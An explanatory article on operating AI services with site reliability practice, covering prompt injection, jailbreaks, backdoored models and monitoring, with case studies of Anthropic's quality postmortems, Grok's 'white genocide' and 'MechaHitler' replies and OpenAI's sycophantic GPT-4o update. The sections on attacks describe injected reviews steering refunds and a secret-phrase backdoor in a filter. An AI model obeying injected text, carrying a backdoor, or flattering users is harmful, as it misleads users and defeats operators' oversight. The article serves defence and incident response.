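# Handling prompt injection, hostile inputs and model compromise in the operation of AI services

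## How a model service is run, and what can attack it

An AI service consists of a large language model, a program that writes text from patterns it picked up in training, and the ordinary software through which customers reach it. Companies run these services much as they run any big website, using a discipline called site reliability engineering (SRE). Engineers measure the service against reliability targets, automate its operation, take turns on call, follow written procedures when something breaks and afterwards write up what went wrong. SRE took shape at Google in the early 2000s, and its founders had in mind crashed servers, overloaded networks and bad software releases. An AI service can fail in all these ways, but it can also fail because someone sent it a cleverly worded message or tampered with the model itself. Operators have had to work out how far their existing practices apply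 to these attacks.

### One request, start to finish

A customer tells an online shop's support assistant that her kettle arrived broken and she would like her money back. Her message goes first to a gateway, the component that receives requests, checks identity and limits, and passes the requests to a model. The gateway confirms that she has logged in and hasn't sent too many messages in the past minute. Next, the message goes through an input filter. A filter is a classifier, often a smaller model, that screens a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. This one finds nothing wrong with her message.

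The model has never seen this shop's refund rules, so the service looks them up. This step, called retrieval, fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. Here the documents are the returns policy, the customer's order and perhaps a few product reviews that mention broken kettles. The service then assembles the prompt. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions (be polite, refund up to £50, never discuss other customers), comes first, followed by the retrieved documents and then the customer's message. Markers separate the parts, but the model still receives them as one long run of text, which causes much of the trouble described below.

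The inference engine is the software that loads model weights and computes replies to requests. It produces each reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a set of weighted candidates. An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it.

Sometimes the model produces a tool call instead, which is a request to run an action in another system, such as sending mail or querying a database. For the kettle, it would be a request to the payments system to return £34. Software outside the model carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything through the engine again. One message can go through this loop many times. In an article by the software security company ReversingLabs, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security describes "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes" for a single user request. The stages and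 their order also vary between services. Some operators also filter retrieved documents, and many simple services have no retrieval or tools.

Operators keep changing the parts of the service behind this path. They replace the weights, the billions of numbers a model learned in training, whenever they release a new version. They edit the system prompt, which takes a minute and affects every conversation at once. They update dependencies, the packages of third-party code that the gateway, the engine and the tools run on. They also issue and renew secrets, the keys and passwords the service uses to access other systems, such as the payments system.

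When something breaks, operators first check for a recent change, and the quickest remedy is often a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the model, prompt or code. After an attack, the operator needs to roll back to a known-good version, meaning a stored version whose origin and integrity somebody has verified. A rollback doesn't fix a stolen key, which someone has to revoke and replace. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, therefore advises operators to keep an inventory of their datasets, models, prompts and dependencies, and to decide in advance who may put new weights into production.

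### Targets, alerts and the people on call

SRE teams first choose a service level indicator (SLI), a measured property of the service such as the share of requests answered correctly. They then set a target for it, called a service level objective (SLO). If the SLO is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the SLO permits. Out of ten million requests in that period, ten thousand may fail. A team with error budget left can make a risky release, while one that has used it up will usually stop releasing and fix problems.

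To know whether a fault deserves waking somebody, teams look at how fast it eats the budget. They call this the burn rate:

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ error rate that the SLO permits

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the 30 days. If 1.44% of the shop's requests start failing and the SLO permits 0.1%, the burn rate is 1.44 ÷ 0.1, or 14.4. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so if traffic is steady, one hour at this rate uses 14.4 ÷ 720 of the budget, or 2%. If the fault isn't fixed, it will use up the whole budget in 50 hours. Many teams would send a page for this, which is an alert that calls the on-call responder immediately, at any hour. A burn rate of 2 would take 15 days to use up the budget, so it can wait until morning.

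The responder who answers the page opens a runbook, which lists the steps for handling one kind of incident. A playbook is a published template from which a team can write its own runbooks. In a serious incident, an incident commander takes over coordination and decisions and leaves the debugging to others. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, the commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, AI engineers do the technical work, and the legal team is accountable for what the company tells outsiders. After the incident, the team writes a postmortem describing what happened, the causes and the resulting changes. A good postmortem is blameless, so that people describe their own mistakes frankly, and it gives every follow-up task an owner and a deadline.

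All of this depends on telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics and traces that a running system records about itself. For AI services, CoSAI proposes adding prompt logs, content filter decisions and traces of tool use. It would also make the whole routine part of a response lifecycle that starts with preparation and ends with review.

### Three ways to attack the service

**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can enter it as an ordinary user, through the gateway. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a document, web page or message that reaches the model through retrieval or the result of a tool call. For example, someone could post a review of the kettle that tells the assistant to grant full refunds. Retrieval fetches the review, prompt assembly places it near the operator's instructions, and the model may act on it. The customer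 using the assistant has done nothing wrong and may never see the review.

The damage an attack can do depends on the last stage of the path. An assistant that can only talk may give a foolish reply, but one that can call the payments system can move money. The attacker doesn't need the payments key, because the assistant can already use it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) compares this second case to the "confused deputy", an old problem in computer security in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority.

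**Adversarial inputs** are designed to make a model or filter fail. They include jailbreaks, which seek output the operator forbids. For example, a user might reword a prohibited request until the input filter misses it and the model complies. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who wants the answer itself. Adversarial inputs need not be text. CoSAI gives the example of tape on a speed limit sign that causes a car's autopilot to read 85 mph as 35. In practice, the term overlaps with prompt injection, and people in the field use both rather loosely.

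**Model compromise** is the unauthorised change, theft or control of a model's weights, system prompt or serving software. It happens behind the request path, in the components that operators change. An intruder with a stolen password could copy the weights, or replace them with a version that has a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. CoSAI lists a backdoor in which a secret phrase makes a classifier label harmful content as safe. If the shop uses that classifier as its output filter, anyone who knows the phrase can get harmful content past it, while the filter still works for everyone else.

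Security teams will find model compromise the most familiar of these threats, because attackers often get in through a password, a server or a software package. Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that AI systems still depend on such ordinary resources and that conventional testing still applies to them. Their contribution concerns attacks that leave all of these resources intact.

### Where outage practice falls short

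The shop's gateway counts a request as failed if it times out or returns an error code. A harmful answer comes back on time with a success code, so the SLI counts it as a success. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company's analysts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, causing it to mark a serious incident as minor and never pass it to a human. The assistant fails at its job even though the attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server.

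One remedy is to measure the answers themselves, and CoSAI recommends adding safety measures to the SLOs of live services. But bad answers are hard to catch even without an attacker, and error budgets are poorly suited to attacks. If the assistant revealed other people's addresses in 50 conversations out of a million, and the team managed to count every one as an error, that would still be 0.005% of requests and a burn rate of 0.05, too low to page anyone. An error budget counts all failures equally. That is reasonable for timeouts, but a team would want a page on the first confirmed case of stolen data, whatever the percentage.

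A fault in a model's behaviour can be harder to reproduce than an ordinary bug, which an engineer can trigger again, fix and then check. A model may answer the same message differently the next time because the engine samples its tokens, or because the retrieved documents or earlier conversation have changed. If an attack works once in twenty tries, an engineer who replays it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work. To show with 95% confidence that a fix has brought the success rate below one in twenty, she would need 59 clean replays in a row, assuming the tries are independent. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want security testers to report how often an attack succeeded and under what conditions, whereas one working demonstration used to be enough. The operator also has to save the full prompt, including documents, at the time of the request, because the customer's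 message alone may not be enough to reconstruct what happened.

Often there is no patch, and this changes operations more than any other difficulty. By comparison, programmers largely know how to prevent SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. They send the command and the user's data to the database separately, in a parameterised query, so that the database doesn't run the data as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that language models have no equivalent. Instructions and data share the prompt, so "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero."

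Steve Wilson founded the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP (2026)). He used to think SQL injection was a good comparison for prompt injection. He told ReversingLabs that prompt injection once seemed avoidable with enough care, but that practitioners now regard it as inevitable. Operators can retrain a filter to recognise known wordings and restore clean weights after a model compromise, but they currently can't ship a model that reliably distinguishes the operator's instructions from a stranger's.

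The remaining defences are containment, which stops an incident from spreading before anyone has removed its cause, and limits set beforehand on what a misled model can reach. The leaders of the OWASP project make this their main advice. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes them as saying, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that the approach appeals because a model's permissions can be fixed rules, even though its behaviour is a matter of probability. For example, the shop's assistant might hold a key that gives access to one customer's order, expires within minutes and allows refunds of no more than £50.

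Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with the advice in principle but worries about how people will apply it. He expects security teams to add layers of approval to systems whose behaviour is new on every run and so can't be approved in advance. He would rather they detect failures quickly, trace the cause and prevent a recurrence, and he told ReversingLabs that security for AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) will come to look a lot like site reliability engineering. He may well be right about that, but feedback comes after the event, so actions that can't be reversed need limits in place beforehand. The shop can recover a refund, for example, but not a customer list that the assistant has mailed to a stranger.

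### How common the attacks are

The best-known attempt to rank these threats is the 2026 edition of the OWASP list, which came out in August. Earlier rankings relied on a vote by practitioners, but this time the project also checked the vote against records of things that had gone wrong. OWASP says in its announcement that the edition draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" but gives no exact number. According to Wilson, as reported by ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and built classifiers to read them. About 14% of the records lacked enough detail to sort, which left 6,639.

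The vote counted for 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for 25%. Help Net Security reports that the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgment. They thought 25% was still enough to move an entry where the vote and the data differed widely.

Prompt injection again ranked first among LLM risks, and disclosure of sensitive information stayed second. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system too much power to act on its own, rose from sixth to third. Supply chain risks and the poisoning of data and models, the entries closest to model compromise, ranked fourth and fifth. Adversarial inputs have no entry of their own. The definition of prompt injection in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not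 intend, which is broad enough to include most jailbreaks.

Prompt injection is the top entry, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts alone. The project attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams fight injection hard, so fewer successful attacks end up in public databases. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, and it finished seventh.

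It is plausible that defences keep the counts low, but the counts can't establish this. They would also be low if attackers rarely tried, if attacks succeeded and nobody noticed, or if companies noticed and kept quiet. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because a harmful answer easily passes for a successful one. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many attacks people attempted and against how many services, which public databases don't record.

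How attacks rank also depends heavily on which database is searched. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the security advisories that GitHub, the code-hosting site, published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found 295 that mentioned language models or related software, took a random sample of 100 from those affecting packages with a real or possible connection to such models, and sorted the sample by hand into the categories of OWASP's 2025 list. Supply chain risks applied to 44% of them, excessive agency to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. Prompt injection therefore ranks third here, though it would miss the top ten in another public record. It is not very surprising that supply chain risks come first, since the database exists to record flaws in packages that other software depends on.

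GitHub's advisories have no field to show whether a language model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues searched for keywords and then checked the 133 affected packages by hand. Thirty-three of them, accounting for 35 advisories, had nothing to do with language models. The search would have missed any advisory that concerned a model but used none of the keywords.

An advisory also describes a flaw that someone has found, whether or not attackers have used it. An injection against one company's private assistant will seldom produce an advisory, because there is no shared package to warn others about. The shop with the kettle can use these sources to rank the threats it faces, but not to estimate how many of next month's ten million requests will be attacks or how many of those will succeed. For those estimates it has only its own telemetry, and a count of what the filters blocked omits the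 attacks that got past them.

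## How Anthropic missed bad answers from a service that looked healthy

Telemetry can miss serious trouble even when nobody is attacking. In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began complaining that its answers had got worse. They were right, and Anthropic took until mid-September to find and fix all the faults. An SLI based on timeouts and error codes would not have caught the bad answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives more detail about the company's servers than it usually shares.

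### Three faults in three weeks

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. Three separate faults arose in August.

| Fault | Began | Models | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 August (Opus 4.1), 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
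| Token-selection error | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version with a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the one before, so some users could get several bad answers in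 a row while others noticed nothing.

A misconfiguration on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The token-selection error came from a shortcut Anthropic used, called approximate top-k. Before drawing the next token, the engine has to find the most probable candidates, which is slow when a model is spread over dozens of chips. Approximate top-k is fast and should only make mistakes among the least likely tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished because some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, and they added a patch to work around it. In August 2025 they fixed the precision mismatch and removed the patch. But the patch had also been hiding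 a bug in approximate top-k, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic caught the corrupted output first, probably because its symptoms were the most obvious. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an early public notice of a 56.5-hour problem with Opus 4.1, ending early on 28 August, which matches the dates of the corrupted output. By then the routing fault had been running for three weeks. On 9 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved the routing and token-selection faults. Three days later it added that the token-selection fault had also affected Opus 3. It never reproduced that fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, to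 be safe. The routing fix didn't reach every platform until 18 September.

### Why it took weeks

People complain about AI models all the time, and Willison remarked that complaints of declining quality often prove unfounded. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the August reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

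The reports also contradicted one another. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, and many users had no trouble. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

Anthropic's evaluations, which are sets of graded test questions, didn't detect the problems users were describing. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a model writes one absurd word but still reaches the right result, a grader that checks only the result will pass it. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. An evaluation can detect a routing fault only if its questions take the same route as customers' messages.

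Anthropic's privacy controls also limit engineers' access to user conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback. These limits are reasonable, but they meant engineers often lacked the examples of bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) and complained that Anthropic's response was simply to add more evaluations. His criticism is fair for token selection, because engineers can compare the shortcut's output with an exact answer on thousands of inputs without grading any prose. They would still have to test the right batch sizes and model configurations, because the bug appeared only with some of them.

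### Claude Code goes wrong in a different way

Seven months later, Anthropic explained another long run of complaints in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026. The company blamed three changes to the product around the models. The models' weights had stayed the same, and customers who called the models directly through the API, the interface for other companies' software, saw no effect.

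On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering, from high to medium because long reasoning had made the screen appear frozen. Users preferred better answers to faster ones, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped code to clear old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The code should have done this once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had chosen its current approach. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line four days later.

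Two of the three changes got past Anthropic's internal tests, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes all three as failures of that testing. One of these two, the caching bug, also passed human and automated code review, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which few tests would include. For the third change, tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company misjudged what users wanted and accepted this in exchange for speed.

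Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign that the system prompt line did harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions or the margin of error, and a team that runs enough evaluations will probably see a drop in one of them by chance. But removing the line had almost no downside, so Anthropic was sensible not to wait for better evidence.

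Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the exact version that customers use. It also promises to release changes that could make answers worse gradually, with a "soak period" in which engineers monitor the running change. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that publishing the postmortem was constructive, but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

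Meanwhile, according to InfoQ, a user named Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching before it edited code to editing straight away. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her report, but her method is useful because it needs no test questions. An operator can track how often an assistant reads a file before changing it, and nobody has to read the conversation.

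### How many test questions are enough

The online shop's team could use answer quality as an SLI by regularly sending the assistant questions with known answers, such as whether the returns policy covers a kettle that the customer dropped, and measuring the share it gets right. These questions have to go through the real gateway, with the same filters, retrieval and system prompt as customers' questions, so that the SLI measures the service customers actually use.

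Suppose the assistant normally gets 80% right and the team wants to notice a fall to 77%. The statistics consultancy Select Statistics gives a standard formula for the number of graded answers needed in each group, meaning before and after the fall:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.77 and 0.80. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a two-sided test at the 5% level, so when nothing has changed, the test will wrongly show a rise or fall one time in twenty. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The formula then gives 7.84 × (0.1771 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0009, so the team needs about 2,940 graded answers from before the change and the same number from after it.

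Large falls are much easier to spot. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power* gives 295 answers per group for detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 79% takes more than 25,000 per group.

All this costs money, especially when each question is a long programming task. One public tracker ran 50 coding tasks a day, and its maker admitted on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the daily results were too uncertain to be very useful. The maker put the cost at $100 to $150 a day through the API. At that rate, 2,940 tasks would cost about $5,900 to $8,800.

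Detecting a decline takes fewer questions if the same ones are asked before and after, and only those whose marks changed are compared. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, recommended comparing models question by question in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), ten months before the first postmortem. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, to the same problem. If 1,000 questions produce 100 changed marks and the model is as good as before, about half the changes should be from right to wrong and half the other way, like tosses of a fair coin. A split of 65 to 35 means a net loss of 30 correct answers, or three percentage points, and a fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses less than once in 500 tries. When a tenth of the marks change, that paper's formula gives about 870 questions, each asked twice,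 as the number needed to catch a three-point fall. If the model's sampling is more random, more marks change and the method saves fewer questions.

Some marks change for harmless reasons. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, ran one model twice under identical conditions with random sampling turned off, and 1.3% of the marks still changed because of tiny rounding differences. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Accuracy barely moved because the changes went in both directions. An alert should therefore depend on how strongly the changes lean in one direction, since alerting on the number of changed answers would mostly produce false alarms.

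These sums can easily go wrong if the team treats related questions, such as ten rewordings of one question about refunds, as independent. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was about three times what the simple formula gave. Frequent testing can also mislead the team, because a check with a 5% false alarm rate, run every hour, will raise more than one false alarm a day on average. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which the team limits the rate of false alarms and then tries to detect real changes as quickly as possible.

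### Looking in the right place

An average over the whole service can hide a severe fault in a small part of it. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were, but suppose their accuracy fell from 80% to 40%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall score would drop by only 0.32 points, and by the formula above the team would need about 250,000 answers per group to detect the drop. If the team tested each server pool separately, about 20 answers from each would be enough. With a limited grading budget, it makes sense to compare hardware types and server pools before enlarging the overall sample.

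*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise comparison that needs no answer key. An answer from production is run through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, the number that fixes the engine's random draws. More than 98% of the tokens usually match, and the method scores how far the others are from what the copy would have picked. To imitate a bug like Anthropic's, the researchers made an engine ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and choose at random from a shortlist. They detected this reliably on a small model. On a larger one, the simplest version of their score missed the mildest form of the bug when they allowed for normal differences between GPU types. It caught that form when the trusted copy ran on matching hardware, so a company with three kinds of chip would probably want a trusted copy for each.

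A canary release exposes a small share of traffic to a change before everyone gets it. Anthropic already used canaries in 2025, but a canary only helps if the team measures the right thing. If the shop sent 1% of its ten million monthly requests to a new version, the team would have to grade nearly all of those requests, about 3,300 a day, to see a three-point fall within a day. Customers' questions also have no known correct answers to grade against. The team would do better to send its fixed questions to the canary servers. Even then, a short canary test would have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an idle hour, and no canary in early August could have revealed the effect of the August 29 load balancing change.

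User reports gave Anthropic its earliest warning both times. A team can make such reports more useful by counting complaints per thousand conversations, separately for each model, version and type of hardware. Reports also ease the privacy problem, since the user has chosen to share the conversation. Reports work badly for automated jobs, where nobody reads the output. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in a pipeline, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

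### Telling a fault from an attack

Neither case was an attack. Anthropic traced all six problems to product decisions, configuration mistakes and bugs. But an engineer reading the complaints on 30 August 2025 couldn't have known that. An intruder who put altered weights on some of the servers, added a line to the system prompt or tampered with token selection could also have made answers somewhat worse for some users without any errors showing on the dashboard.

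Detecting a change doesn't reveal who made it. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 commercial model endpoints every hour for more than four months. They sent a single letter, "x", and recorded the probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply. At GPT-4.1 prices this costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, and in laboratory tests it could detect a single step of extra training. But they deliberately didn't try to distinguish an update to the GPU software from an edited system prompt or a backdoor. That difference matters to the operator, though it may not matter to a researcher who only needs stable results.

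The deployment log is the quickest place to look. If answers got worse soon after a release and recover after a rollback, the cause is probably a fault. If a prompt or file changed without a matching release, the responder should call the security team. A matching release doesn't rule out an attack, because an intruder with a stolen password can use the normal release process, so the responder should also ask the person named in the log whether they made the change.

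The responder next compares the hashes of the running files with those of a known-good version. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that its own hashes reveal changes only to the files they cover. Anthropic would have learned little from matching hashes for the weights in either case, because the problems were in routing, server configuration, token selection and the product's own code and prompt. Operators need hashes for those parts as well.

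If identical files produce good answers on GPUs and bad ones on TPUs, a compiler bug is more likely than tampering, because altered weights would usually cause trouble on both. But an intruder who controls only a few servers could produce a similar pattern, so the responder should still check the file hashes on the affected machines.

It also helps to check whether the failures cluster by input or account. Bad answers caused by a backdoor or an indirect prompt injection tend to share a phrase, a source or a sender. Infrastructure faults usually have little to do with a message's content, but they can still cluster by account, as the misrouted requests did because follow-ups went back to the same server, or by session, as with the Claude Code bug. The responder can tell these causes apart by replaying a failed request more than once, with its full prompt, on a known-good server and from a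 different account. If it keeps failing there, something in the input is probably the cause. If it fails only on the original machine, the machine needs investigating.

A rollback may stop the problem whatever the cause, but it can also overwrite the evidence, so the responder should first save copies of the running files, prompts and logs.

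## How xAI and OpenAI withdrew harmful changes to live models

A rollback is easiest when the operator knows which change did the harm and has kept the previous version. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each withdrew changes that had made a live chatbot behave badly, and both published accounts of what happened. xAI said someone had made the first of its two changes without permission, and it blamed the second on a software update. OpenAI had tested and approved its change.

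| Change | Went live | Noticed | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April | By 27 April | Prompt patch late on 27 April, full rollback 28–29 April |
| Grok's system prompt | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. | Same day | Within hours |
| Code upstream of Grok | 7 July, about 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July | 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. |

### Grok's two bad updates

Users of Musk's social network X can call xAI's chatbot, Grok, into a conversation by typing its name. On 14 May, people who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary or HBO's name changes got replies about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users posted examples, and the replies stopped within a few hours. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone also deleted many of the replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

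xAI then announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company already reviewed prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got round the review. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported, xAI made three promises. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed.

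A similar incident had happened in February, when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet," and added that the system was working as it should (Fortune, 2025). In a blameless postmortem, xAI would have asked why one person could change the prompt for everybody without a colleague's approval, which happened again three months later.

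The July episode was worse, with Grok praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a code update upstream of the bot that had added retired instructions to the prompt, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Engineers tested the instructions and blamed three of them, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply just like a human. With these lines in place, Grok tended to echo any hate speech already in the thread.

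xAI said that it normally tests a new model by itself and then tests the whole bot, with its prompt and tools. It didn't say whether the July update had gone through these tests. A team could easily skip them for a change that touches neither the model nor the prompt file.

Outsiders who read xAI's published prompts looked for the cause in the wrong lines. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Simon Willison at first thought this was the likely cause. After xAI published its explanation, he found that the text it blamed had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the copying. Even an automatic copy of the prompt file would have missed the July instructions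 if the code added them afterwards, which is another reason to save the full prompt with each request.

It is also unclear how much of the July behaviour came from the prompt. xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. But on 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that a prompt edit could not push other companies' models into this kind of behaviour. Both explanations can be partly right. The added lines may have triggered a tendency already in the model's weights, in which case deleting the lines stopped the posts but left the tendency in place.

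### An approved update that flattered people

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison called that short statement "relatively thin". He much preferred OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of a good outage postmortem.

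The update combined several changes to training, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model passed its offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (which gives some users the new version and others the old) seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, so managers had only these testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. They relied on the results, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

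OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread complaints from users before the rollback. As in Anthropic's two cases, users did much of the work of detecting the problem.

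### Whether the companies kept their promises

xAI did publish prompts for a while. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that it was releasing them regularly, whereas OpenAI published none for its frontier systems. By September 2026 the repository was ten months out of date. xAI had last updated it on 18 November 2025, though it had changed other repositories that same September. The company may have left its prompts alone for ten months, but this seems unlikely, since it changed them at least three times in under two weeks in July 2025. In a 2026 post, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

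Outsiders can't easily check whether xAI now enforces review. As for round-the-clock monitoring, the July update ran overnight, and xAI reported noticing the bad replies in the morning. It began investigating at once but left Grok posting until mid-afternoon. When a bot is posting harmful replies in public, an on-call responder should be able to switch it off before looking for the cause. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave xAI an F and found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". This is only indirect evidence about monitoring, because safety teams and on-call teams do different jobs and xAI hadn't answered the institute's survey.

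OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch. It kept the first promise. The system card (a safety report published with a model) for GPT-5, released in August 2025, includes measurements of sycophancy. OpenAI reported that in early tests on live traffic, the rate was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. In October OpenAI added tests of related behaviour, including emotional reliance (an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot).

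The second promise is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that both versions of GPT-5.1 regressed slightly on emotional reliance, and that one also regressed slightly on mental health. It released the model anyway and said it would keep investigating the mental health results after launch. Early measurements from live traffic suggested a small improvement on mental health, though with low statistical confidence. A slight drop on deliberately difficult test conversations needn't block a release, but the promise doesn't commit a company to much unless it states beforehand how large a drop would block one.

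### Releasing a change in steps

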